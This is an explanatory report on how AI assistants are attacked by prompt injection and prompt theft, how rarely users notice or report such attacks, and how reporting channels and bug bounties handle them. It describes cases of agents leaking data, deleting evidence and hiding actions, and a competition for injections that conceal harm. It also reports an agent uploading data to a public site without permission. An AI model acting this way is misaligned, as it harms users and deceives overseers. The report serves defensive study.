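Some thefts do leave a visible sign. Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack made its assistant leak data from private channels through a link. The user could see the link and question it, as Ines did. In a 2025 case from the same list, a developer asked an assistant to look through the open problem reports on a GitHub project. One report contained an injection that made the assistant publish data from the developer's private projects. That leak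 was public, so any visitor could have noticed it and warned the developer.

### Prompts exposed by storage, forwarding or resale

The company whose name is on an assistant often doesn't run the model. It may send each request to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards it to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that every company in this chain can see the full prompt and reply. Users can't see the chain and may not recognise the names in it. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, November 2026) reported that a breach at the provider Fireworks AI had exposed some chats from the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product.

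Stored copies create a risk even if the provider made them for a harmless purpose. Together AI, another provider, saved samples of customers' prompts on four days in June and July 2026 for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then put a password-like credential into a public code repository. An intruder used the credential to open the private store and download the samples.

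An intruder can also read prompts as they arrive, without needing a stored copy. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in through a flaw in SGLang, a widely available program for running models. According to the report, the intruder could have watched users' requests on one server on November 8, including requests in the company's confidential mode, but access alone doesn't prove that the intruder looked at them.

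HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, found a way to detect this kind of copying from outside, which he describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Between July and November 2026, his team sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing *canary tokens*, unique fake secrets that trigger an alert when somebody uses them. Each prompt had its own web links and login details, including keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud service that worked but gave access to nothing. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any attempt to use it showed that someone had read that prompt, and the team could look up which service had received it.

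The alarms exposed breaches at three providers, the earliest dating from mid-July. None of the providers knew until the researchers told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. The researchers had planted a couple of hundred Amazon keys, each in a single request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request from those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. Secrets from two of the providers turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker probably broke into both.

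The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. Users could not have noticed these thefts, because the rejected requests never produced a reply. Users whose requests did go through had no reason to see anything odd in the answers. The providers handled real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos considers it almost certain the attackers copied those too.

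Some of the stolen prompts carried a request for Zero Data Retention, a setting that is supposed to stop the provider from keeping a prompt after answering it. Constantin quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Three is a minimum, because a canary token detects a thief only if he uses it. Someone who copied prompts just to read them, or who recognised the token, would have gone undetected.

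Other prompts leaked through resellers, without a break-in. On one online marketplace, people resell access to models, and requests go to whoever offers the lowest price. Some sellers, who looked like private individuals on home internet connections, had turned on logging and were collecting the prompts they handled. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand. One of the keys he tested had reached the marketplace through a separate router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. Another seller added about 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, of hidden text to every prompt. This might have affected the replies, so it is the only finding here that a customer could conceivably have noticed.

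A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened links from more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because a program may have opened it automatically. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, the Chinese company MiniMax gave this explanation for its own systems on November 24, saying that a security monitor had extracted links from some requests, stored them and visited some of them. MiniMax said it had since disabled the monitor on the routes it had confirmed, and that it found no sign in the requests it checked that the rest of the text had reached third parties.

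An automatic scanner can't account for everything, though. The Hacker News reports that 24 days after the team sent one prompt, somebody posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

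On November 22, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the no-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer particular models). It didn't name the three providers, so they may not be the three that Dragos found breached. Some of the endpoints lost the label only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Moore's method to run such tests continuously. It also notified all potentially affected customers directly, because not every provider had published an account of the incident.

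## How often users notice and report an attack

The customers whose prompts leaked through hacked providers had nothing to notice. Many injections do show something on the screen, so a report depends on whether the user notices a problem and tells someone. Researchers have measured how often people notice a compromised AI agent (an assistant that carries out tasks with tools). Nobody seems to have measured how often they then report it, so the best available guide is phishing, which employees have been reporting to their IT departments for years.

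### How many people notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an AI agent that would misbehave. They used HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with a working inbox, realistic CVs and a full code repository. Each participant did three of its nine tasks, which the instructions presented as normal work, with no mention of a security test.

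Something went wrong in every task. Hidden text in a job advert made the agent write "Universität" for "University" in an English cover letter. A tampered medical questionnaire made it report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed. In a travel task, the agent added $10 to one taxi company's fare so that a rival looked cheaper. In an email task, it sent personal details to the attacker, then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. One task had no attacker, but an agent that had just booked a health appointment mentioned the user's heart surgery in a flight booking.

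Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked participants in a questionnaire whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, but counted a correct identification only if the participant could also describe how the attack worked.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The table shows the share of tasks in which people noticed something, overall and then for people with advanced IT or coding skills.

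| Warning | Everyone | Technical experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder with every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupts when output looks suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

People correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time when they saw only the notice at the start. With interrupting alerts, the figure seems to have been 17.2%, though the paper labels these two numbers inconsistently.

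According to Li and colleagues' method section, random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The results are probably based on the second set, because only those sizes give the overall noticing rate of 14.1%. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, and if the assignment wasn't random, the comparison between warnings is weaker than it looks.

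The rates are also shares of tasks, although the abstract describes 8.6% as a share of participants. The figure matches 47 of the 549 tasks done by 183 people, but no whole number of those people gives 8.6%. Of all 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. The per-task rate is more useful here because a victim may encounter a particular attack only once.

The difference between 20% and 25% is 36 versus 45 of 180 tasks, which could easily be chance. The increase from 8.6% is too large to explain that way. But the interrupting alert appears only when the output already looks suspicious, so software that can show it has already done much of the detecting, and a user report adds less. Even with that alert, people noticed nothing in three quarters of the tasks.

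How much the alert helped depended on the task. The share of users who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for taxi fares and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, since a strange spelling is easy to confirm but users have to look up the real fare to confirm that one is wrong. The groups were small, though. If the 60 people were spread evenly over the tasks, 15% is three people out of 20.

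### Why technical experts did no better

Li and colleagues call the lower rate among technical experts the "Expert's Paradox". They think experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's output but trust the process that produced it. For example, a programmer may check whether a suggested software package does what is needed without asking why the agent chose it. In the task where the agent recommended a malicious package, no expert who had seen only the opening notice detected anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of non-experts.

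This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports no significance test for the gap. With the opening notice, experts noticed something in 14 of 207 tasks and non-experts in 33 of 342, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The evidence is not much stronger when all three kinds of warning are pooled (44 of 357 tasks for experts, 84 of 552 for non-experts). It is safer to conclude that technical skill gave no visible advantage.

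The evidence for a link with education is somewhat stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, a statistically significant difference. About three quarters of the participants had felt sure they could spot problems in an AI system's output, but they did no better than the rest.

### Is 8.6% too high or too low?

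The 8.6% figure is probably higher than the rate at which users notice attacks outside a study. The questionnaire asked people directly whether anything was odd, which real users normally aren't asked, and "unsure" counted as noticing. Every task contained a fault, so we can't tell how often the same people would have answered "yes" or "unsure" about clean output. The sample questionnaire in the paper also reveals the attack and asks how serious it was, so anyone who then filled in the form for another task already had a hint.

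However, real users may notice more than the participants did. The participants played roles with invented material, so they lacked much of the private knowledge that makes user reports useful. A real traveller knows whether she wanted the airline to hear about her surgery, and a real manager may remember what the taxi cost last week.

The low rate fits what happens with ordinary mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed the automatic checks, or had a defect that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence they found. In earlier interviews by the same team, one person said that a made-up citation "snapped me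 out of it".

### Attacks designed to stay hidden

An attacker will want to avoid alerting the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which contestants wrote indirect injections. To win, an injection had to make the agent do specific harm and keep the user from finding out. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with a $40,000 prize pool, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

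In one scenario, a user asks her assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal to her, and she misses the deadline.

Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used two checks. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The response had to clear a threshold of 7 on each. The standard criterion was concealment, which a response failed if the agent mentioned suspicious content, hesitated or asked for confirmation. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Seven scenarios tested only the action, and two tested only the response.

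By this standard, attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the contestants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked for the vendors' extra filters to be off. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

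The share of harmful actions that stayed hidden is more relevant to user reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the response. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% of harmful cases passed. So even though contestants were trying to hide what they had done, the response failed the check in roughly half of the harmful cases for Gemini and three quarters for Claude.

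A response that failed a check doesn't necessarily contain a clue that a person would spot. A language model did the scoring, and a response could fail because the model judged its false explanation unconvincing. Contestants also saw the response before deciding whether to submit it, so it is hard to know how many clumsy attempts the figures leave out. HAT-Lab suggests that most people miss a clue even when it is on the screen.

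### How many victims it takes to get one report

Let q be the chance that a victim both notices an attack and reports it. She stays silent with probability 1 − q. If there are N victims and they act independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N.

For a 95% chance of at least one report, N must be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is about 3/q when q is small.

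HAT-Lab gives a noticing rate but no reporting rate. If we assume, for illustration, that one in ten people who notice something report it, then the 8.6% noticing rate makes q, the chance that a victim reports, 0.0086. At that rate, it takes about 350 victims to reach a 95% chance of at least one report. Using only the 2.7% who correctly identified the attack, it takes about 1,110. The higher rate is the better guide if vague complaints count as reports. They should count, because victims may report a problem without understanding it, as Ines did when she asked where her link came from.

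Each entry in the table is the number of victims needed for a 95% chance of at least one report. This number depends heavily on the assumption.

| Share of victims who notice | 1% of them report | 10% report | 50% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 11,100 | 1,110 | 221 |
| 8.6% | 3,480 | 347 | 69 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 149 | 29 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 119 | 23 |

Making users ten times as likely to report an attack they notice helps as much as making them ten times as likely to notice one. Increasing reporting is probably easier, since a better report button might be enough.

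The formula gives the chance that at least one victim reports the attack, but the first report can come late. At q = 0.0086, it comes, on average, from the 116th victim. N counts only people whose assistant followed the injection. The planted comment on Ines's insurance page worked in 7 of 20 runs. At that rate, there would be 350 victims if about 1,000 people asked for a summary of the page.

The weakest assumption here is that victims report independently of one another. Victims of the same campaign are exposed to the same planted text, so if one of them sees no sign of the attack, the others probably don't either. Suppose that half of all campaigns are invisible to their victims and that victims of the other half report at twice the average rate, 1.72%. The average is still 0.86%, but 347 victims now give only about a 50% chance of a report instead of 95%. Adding victims barely raises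 that chance, because nobody reports the invisible campaigns.

Users also influence whether others notice and report an attack. Colleagues who discuss an odd reply may each assume that someone else has reported it. A public post can instead prompt dozens of people to check their own conversations, but by then someone has already made the first report.

Targeted attacks usually go unreported because N is small. With q at 0.0086, if an attacker writes to ten executives, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them reports the attack. An attacker can also split a large campaign into small ones by rewording the text for each group of 35 victims. Each version then has a 26% chance of being reported, and a report may expose only that version.

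### What phishing reports suggest

There is data on how often people report phishing emails, which try to trick them into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied a company of more than 56,000 people. Over 15 months, 14,733 randomly chosen employees each received eight fake phishing emails. They knew that such exercises happened but not that they were in a study. The company had added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages.

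Employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 test emails, or 9.4%. This rate combines noticing and reporting, so it measures q directly. At that rate, 31 recipients give a 95% chance of at least one report, compared with an estimated 350 or so victims for AI agents. The comparison somewhat overstates how readily people report phishing, because two thirds of the employees saw a warning on the test emails. The 9.4% rate also suggests that assuming only 10% of those who notice an attack will report it may be too low, at least for a workplace with a reporting button and an IT department to support it.

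About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one report would probably come within five minutes.

Employees also kept reporting throughout the 15 months, with no sign of fatigue. Most of those who reported anything did so only a few times, while a small group reported often. Office workers who used computers for varied work reported 22% of their test emails, compared with 7.6% for staff who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop workers. People who were told their reports were correct went on to report more.

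Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. Those figures seem to include reports of the test emails, which were correct by design. Of the 7,191 reports about other mail, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 spam or unwanted newsletters. Only about 18% concerned something worse. An automatic filter handled most of the reports, and the IT department had to judge about 1.5 cases a day.

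The reports of genuine phishing were still useful. Employees sent 918 of them in the last five months, and by searching for similar messages, the company traced these to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

No published study seems to have replicated the reporting results. The same research group's later phishing study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), is about training. Other work offers partial support. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2022 experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which game elements such as leaderboards increased phishing reports. *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) describes software that collected 38,935 phishing reports from public posts in three months, most of them by non-experts. Antivirus programs later flagged 90.2% of the links in those posts, so ordinary people can produce good reports without being asked, at least when the report contains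 a link that can be checked.

### What carries over to AI assistants

The findings about reporting should apply fairly well to AI assistants. If reporting takes one click and users get a response, a large group of them can probably keep reporting for a long time. One good report can help identify many other victims.

Findings about how often people notice phishing emails apply less well to agents. People have learned to be wary of uninvited emails from strangers, but an agent is doing a job the user gave it. As Li and colleagues put it, the user stops asking "Is this safe?" and starts asking "Is this done?" Warnings may even make users less wary. Some HAT-Lab participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards because it had shown them security alerts. Lain and colleagues saw something similar when they sent people who had fallen for a test email to a training page. Those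 people went on to fall for more of the tests than people who never saw the page, and many who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

An employee can report a phishing email before it does any harm, but an agent may already have sent the data by the time its user reads the reply. The user is therefore more comparable to employees who had fallen for a test email. Among those who didn't get the training page, 6% reported the email straight away.

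The recipient of an email can also inspect the sender's address, the text and the link, and go back to them later. Someone using an agent mainly has its final answer. Users can watch the agent work, but many participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and couldn't recall afterwards what the agent had done.

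Users can also read the agent's log, if the product shows one. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in three user studies that basic logs were cumbersome to check. A display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Users also need to know what the agent left out, such as sources it never opened, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists this as a separate problem for designers of such displays.

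Even a user who reads the agent's log carefully can miss a leak, because neither the log nor the result shows what the programs the agent ran actually did, according to *AgentSpy* (2026). The paper also describes a case OpenAI disclosed that involved no attacker. An agent already had the correct data on the machine where it was working, but its browser tool needed a web address to cite, so the agent uploaded the data without permission to a public text-sharing website. A user who saw the address in the answer could easily have taken it for a source.

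## Reporting channels and the evidence a report carries

The channel a user chooses to report odd behavior affects who reads the report and what evidence comes with it. A rating button can send a reviewer the whole conversation without showing what bothered the user. An email to a security team can explain the problem well but give the analyst no way to find the trace.

Products differ, but the table shows the usual pattern.

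| Route | Who reads it first | What comes with it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating button | People who review the quality of replies | Some or all of the conversation | The user's explanation |
| In-product abuse report | People who enforce content rules | The conversation, sometimes with the documents behind it | What the user expected to get |
| Support ticket | Often a chatbot | Whatever the user types | The conversation and its trace |
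| Workplace administrator | The employer's IT staff | Audit logs and saved conversations | The provider's internal records and other customers' cases |
| Bug bounty | Security staff who assess researchers' findings | Steps for repeating the attack | A real victim's session |
| Security mailbox | Security staff | Whatever the sender includes | A conversation identifier |
| Public post | Anyone, including the attacker | A screenshot | Everything outside the picture |

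### Buttons, tickets and administrators

To report a reply in ChatGPT, a user presses the thumbs-down button and picks "Safety or Legal concern" from a list of issues. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported websites and filter out unreliable ones. If that team received Ines's complaint, it might block the insurance page without anyone looking for the 41 other conversations.

According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Gemini's rating button sends the conversation and any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps, and specially trained teams review the feedback. The page doesn't mention web pages that Gemini fetched, and in Ines's case the hidden comment was in a fetched web page. Most users can add a comment to their rating, but people with school accounts or with Gemini Advanced on a work account can't.

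In Gmail and Google's other office apps, Gemini has both a rating button and an abuse report. When a user rates an answer, Google receives the prompt, the answer and the emails or documents behind it only if the user leaves certain boxes ticked (Google, 2026). An employee who unticks them to protect a client's email may also be withholding the email that contains the injection. The abuse report attaches all this material automatically, but Google's listed steps are only to choose a reason, such as spam or fraud, and click "Report". They don't include writing a comment, so the analyst may get the hostile email but have to guess what was wrong with the answer.

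For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft combined a rating with a written report. Researchers typed "/id" in Microsoft 365 Copilot to get the conversation's identifier, pressed thumbs down, and entered "MSRC report" (for Microsoft's security response centre) followed by the identifier. They then described the flaw in the security portal and included the identifier, so that staff could match the description to the conversation. Only participants could earn the event's rewards, but the same arrangement would suit ordinary users, especially if the software filled in the identifier for them.

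Support tickets start with less evidence. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* explains that a virtual assistant answers first and that a human may join if it can't resolve the issue. The assistant could easily tell Ines that AI systems sometimes invent links and treat her question as resolved.

An administrator at the user's workplace can do more. Google gives administrators audit logs of how employees use Gemini and lets them decide how long to keep conversations. If an accountant reports a strange payment instruction in a summary, the administrator can check whether colleagues received the same email. She can't check whether people at other companies did, so the report still has to reach Google.

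Customers of a shop's assistant will probably complain to the shop. The shop can see which customer record its software fetched, but the company running the model has the logs of what the model did with it. Researchers also have to decide which company to tell. In its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft asks them to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but a person looking at a bad Copilot answer can rarely tell which company's part failed.

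Public posts can work quickly, as the Reddit screenshots of strangers' chat titles did in 2023. But a screenshot of leaked data exposes it to more strangers, and a post about an injection alerts the attacker. OpenAI offers a more discreet option for ChatGPT conversations shared by link, which anyone can report without signing in, according to its *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* This option is useful because a shared conversation can contain a hostile prompt, as in the Check Point attack.

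### How bounty rules steer reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws. It is a small channel with detailed reports. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* counts just over 700 paid researchers across all the company's programmes in 2025. A bounty's rules set out what the company regards as a security problem, so they also influence what researchers report and to whom.

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what the programme covers, including attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change data in a flagship product, such as Gmail or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal data.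 It pays nothing for jailbreaks and other content problems, which it asks people to report through the feedback buttons in its products.

Press reports disagreed about whether Google's AI bug bounty programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that it was excluded, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed it among the vulnerabilities covered. They probably disagreed because Google classifies attacks by their effect. An injection that makes Gemini open the victim's windows or send her email to someone else belongs in the programme, but one that only makes Gemini produce rude text is a content problem.

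In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say Google sends content problems to in-product feedback instead of its bounty programme because the feedback records details like the user's context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a good reason to handle jailbreaks that way, since the remedy is usually more training and a bounty report might leave out the model version. The reason is weaker for injections, because reporters often can't tell which kind of problem they have.

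The false security alert in a Gemini email summary is hard to classify. It looks like a content problem because it neither changes nor leaks data, but its purpose is to steal a password. Google pays for reports of some phishing attacks. According to SecurityWeek, these attacks involve persistent web code that an attacker plants on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a warning that it came from a user. A summary that repeats a sentence hidden in one email doesn't clearly qualify.

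OpenAI (2026) explicitly includes prompt injection in the Safety Bug Bounty it opened on March 25, 2026. The programme accepts reports of a third party's text hijacking a victim's agent and making it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Flaws that give someone access to data beyond their permissions, such as cross-user leaks, belong in OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty. Staff can move reports between the two programmes, so choosing the wrong one shouldn't hurt a researcher much.

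Ines's link would probably not qualify, because it appeared in only 7 of 20 runs and OpenAI requires an injection to work at least half the time. The rule is reasonable for deciding whom to pay, but a provider that used it to choose which complaints to investigate would have missed this attack, which affected at least 42 conversations.

Microsoft's standing Copilot bounty programme normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the person who typed them, or for leaks of the system prompt. Content complaints go through the same portal as security reports, under the label "AI derived harm". Microsoft also pays more for better evidence. A high-quality report of a critical code-injection flaw earns $30,000, compared with $10,000 for a low-quality one.

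Anthropic has several separate routes for reports. Its bounty policy of May 2026 covers its infrastructure and code, and directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to a separate email address. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many harmful questions) that reveal information about biological threats. Anthropic also runs a programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking. Its published contact for general security reports is a form on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes. The bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so someone who finds a web page that makes Claude send out private data has to decide whether this is a flaw in the code or a problem with the model's response.

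Researchers complain that valid findings get lost between such categories. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel criticise bounties that accept only security flaws and say they should also cover safety and trustworthiness. They add that many researchers never report the flaws they find, partly because they don't know what to report or to whom. Google's managers admitted, according to TechRadar, that before the new programme "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear".

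*Training Data Vomit* (2026) gives an independent researcher's account of a dispute with Google in June 2026. The researcher describes using an extremely long string of text to make Gemini, as built into Google Search, produce streams of unrelated material, including program code, a personal blog post and, according to the researcher, real people's names and email addresses. Google closed the report as "Intended Behavior", saying that it showed no clear attack scenario, and blocked further comments. The researcher says that more than ten related reports ended the same way and that Google then quietly fixed the fault, which the researcher takes as proof that it was real.

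The post gives only the researcher's account, and its evidence is weak. Models routinely invent working code and convincing diary entries, though the researcher argues that they can't. The post doesn't trace any of the text to a source. It describes the fix as almost immediate in one place and gradual in another. An ordinary update to the model could have had the same effect. The post ends with a day-by-day timeline that it labels as fiction.

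Google may have applied its rules correctly, since only the person who asked for the output saw it. But those rules only determine whether Google pays a reward. If the names and addresses were real, their owners had a privacy problem, and it isn't clear that anyone at Google was responsible for checking after the ticket closed. The label "Intended Behavior" made things worse, because a researcher will naturally read it as meaning that Google wanted Gemini to produce that output.

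Bounty teams receive many poor reports, which gives companies a reason to keep their rules narrow. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product reports in its open-source programme because of this problem, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google's AI programme is separate.

### What a useful report contains

"Where did this link come from?" was enough for the analyst in Ines's case only because the button sent the conversation too. A report that has to stand on its own needs most of the following:

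- The time of the reply, with the time zone. An analyst can then compare it with other events, such as the server change that set off ChatGPT's 2023 leak.
- The conversation identifier, which leads straight to the trace if the provider still has it.
- The product and model version. The provider may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.
- The user's request, and what she expected to get. The trace records only the request.
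- The pages, emails or files involved. A saved copy of a web page is better than its address, because the attacker can edit the page.
- Connected accounts, such as a mailbox or calendar. They show how hostile text could have got in and what data it could have reached.
- The full output as text, including earlier messages. The hostile text may have arrived before the symptom appeared, as in the calendar attack on Gemini.

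A screenshot is a poor substitute for the text. It can show a link's words without its address, and it won't reveal a tiny image that sends data to an attacker's server. An analyst who has the address as text can immediately search for it in other traces. If the address is only visible in a screenshot, she has to retype it, and one wrong character will make the search fail.

With these details, Ines might have written: "At 9.40 this morning, UK time, I asked for a summary of this insurance page. The last line tells me to check my eligibility at an address that I can't find on the page. My email is connected. I haven't opened the link." The software could supply the time, the model version and the identifier. A good form would fill these in and ask Ines whether she expected the link and whether she opened it, since only she can say.

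The flaw report that Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors propose is designed for a different kind of user. It adapts the forms that security researchers use for ordinary software. The reporter identifies the system and gives timestamps, a description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it. The form also has a field for which of the provider's policies the flaw violates, and tags to help staff set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's output, Longpre and colleagues recommend adding statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Some fields are filled in automatically, and others are optional.

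A researcher can provide all this, but a victim usually can't. Ines never saw the comment that caused her link, so she can't say how to reproduce it. But the fields that Longpre and Appel describe don't include what the user intended or which accounts she had connected, which are often the most useful details a victim can add. An analyst can combine the two kinds of report by starting with the victim's description and filling in the technical fields after investigating.

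A comment that fools one assistant may fool others that read the same page, but Ines's report reaches only one provider. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to every affected company and set a delay before publication. They also want reporters to be able to answer the provider's questions while staying anonymous, which a plain company email address doesn't allow.

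### Private data and deleted evidence

The trace that could confirm an attack also contains private information, much of it about people who have never used the assistant. A summary of an inbox, for example, draws on messages from friends, clients and doctors. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a user who has turned off saved history and submits feedback also sends the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. She may reasonably decide not to report a strange link if she asked about a medical problem earlier that day.

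A report of a cross-user leak can spread a stranger's data further if it includes a copy. Under Anthropic's bounty policy, researchers must not keep data they come across and must report any accidental access. An ordinary user could do much the same by giving the conversation identifier and describing the data ("a woman's name and home address") without copying it. The analyst can then read the full output in the trace.

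Providers also limit which of their own staff can read conversations. OpenAI gives access to a limited number of authorised employees and may send selected portions to outside contractors for labelling and safety work. Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before contractors see them. This protects the user, but a contractor who recognises an injection presumably can't tell whose conversation it was, so someone with wider access has to take over before the company can warn the user.

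The evidence may soon be deleted. The table combines retention periods from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's privacy pages with OpenAI's statements about temporary chats and business accounts. Both companies can keep some data longer for security or legal reasons.

| Product and setting | How long the provider normally keeps the conversation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chat | Until the user deletes it |
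| ChatGPT, deleted chat | Up to 30 more days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Set by the employer, with a minimum of 90 days |
| Gemini app, history on | 18 months unless the user or employer changes it |
| Gemini app, history off or temporary chat | 72 hours |
| Gemini in Gmail, Docs and similar apps at work | From 90 days to indefinitely, as the employer decides |
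| Gemini Notebook at work | Until the session ends |

Frightened users may well delete the conversation, which deprives investigators of evidence. OpenAI says neither users nor its support staff can restore a deleted chat. Temporary chats are also hard to report later, because users can't reopen them from their history after leaving them.

Ines's complaint took two days to reach an analyst. If she had been using Gemini with history off, the analyst would have had one day left to find the original conversation. Pressing the feedback button creates a longer-lasting copy. Google keeps reviewed feedback and attached conversations for up to three years, or up to 18 months for feedback from its office apps. If a user emails a security mailbox instead, someone has to read the email in time and save the trace. The button works best on the same day as the conversation, since the extra context it collects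 when history is off goes back only 24 hours.

Ines's feedback preserves only her own conversation. The other people who asked about the insurance page didn't report anything, so their conversations expire on the normal schedule. If they had history off and the analyst doesn't start searching until the fourth day, she may confirm the attack from Ines's copy but find no trace of anyone else it reached.

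## Finding the security reports among the complaints

A saved conversation helps only if someone opens it, but a popular assistant attracts far more complaints than its provider's staff could read. Most of them concern wrong facts, refusals, prices or trouble logging in. Software therefore has to do most of the triage and pick out the few reports that describe attacks, usually written by people who don't know they are describing one.

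### From complaint to analyst

A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Remove duplicates. Someone who presses the button three times has made one report. Three people who send the same words have made three, so the software should match accounts and conversations, not wording.
2. Extract the symptom. "Where did this link come from?" becomes "the reply contains a link the user didn't ask for". The software also copies out the link's address, the time and the model version.
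3. Classify the report. Typical classes are an unrequested link, an unrequested action, a stranger's data, a wrong fact and a rude tone. One report can belong to several.
4. Group similar reports. Two complaints about the same address belong together even if one user calls it an advert and the other calls it a virus.
5. Rank by possible harm. A simple rule is to multiply the chance that the report is real by the harm if it is. A 2% chance that a hospital's assistant is showing patients each other's records should come before a 60% chance that hidden text is making an assistant praise some earbuds.
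6. Pass the top of the list to a person.

The software should save the trace as soon as the third step suggests a security problem, before anyone decides whether the report is real, because the provider may delete the original within days.

Filtering out short reports early on can lose good ones. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analysed app-store reviews of six assistants after discarding every review shorter than ten words. This removed 34,530 of 52,080 reviews, about two thirds. The filter was reasonable for a study of opinions, but it would have removed Ines's six-word complaint.

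### Why users' own labels mislead

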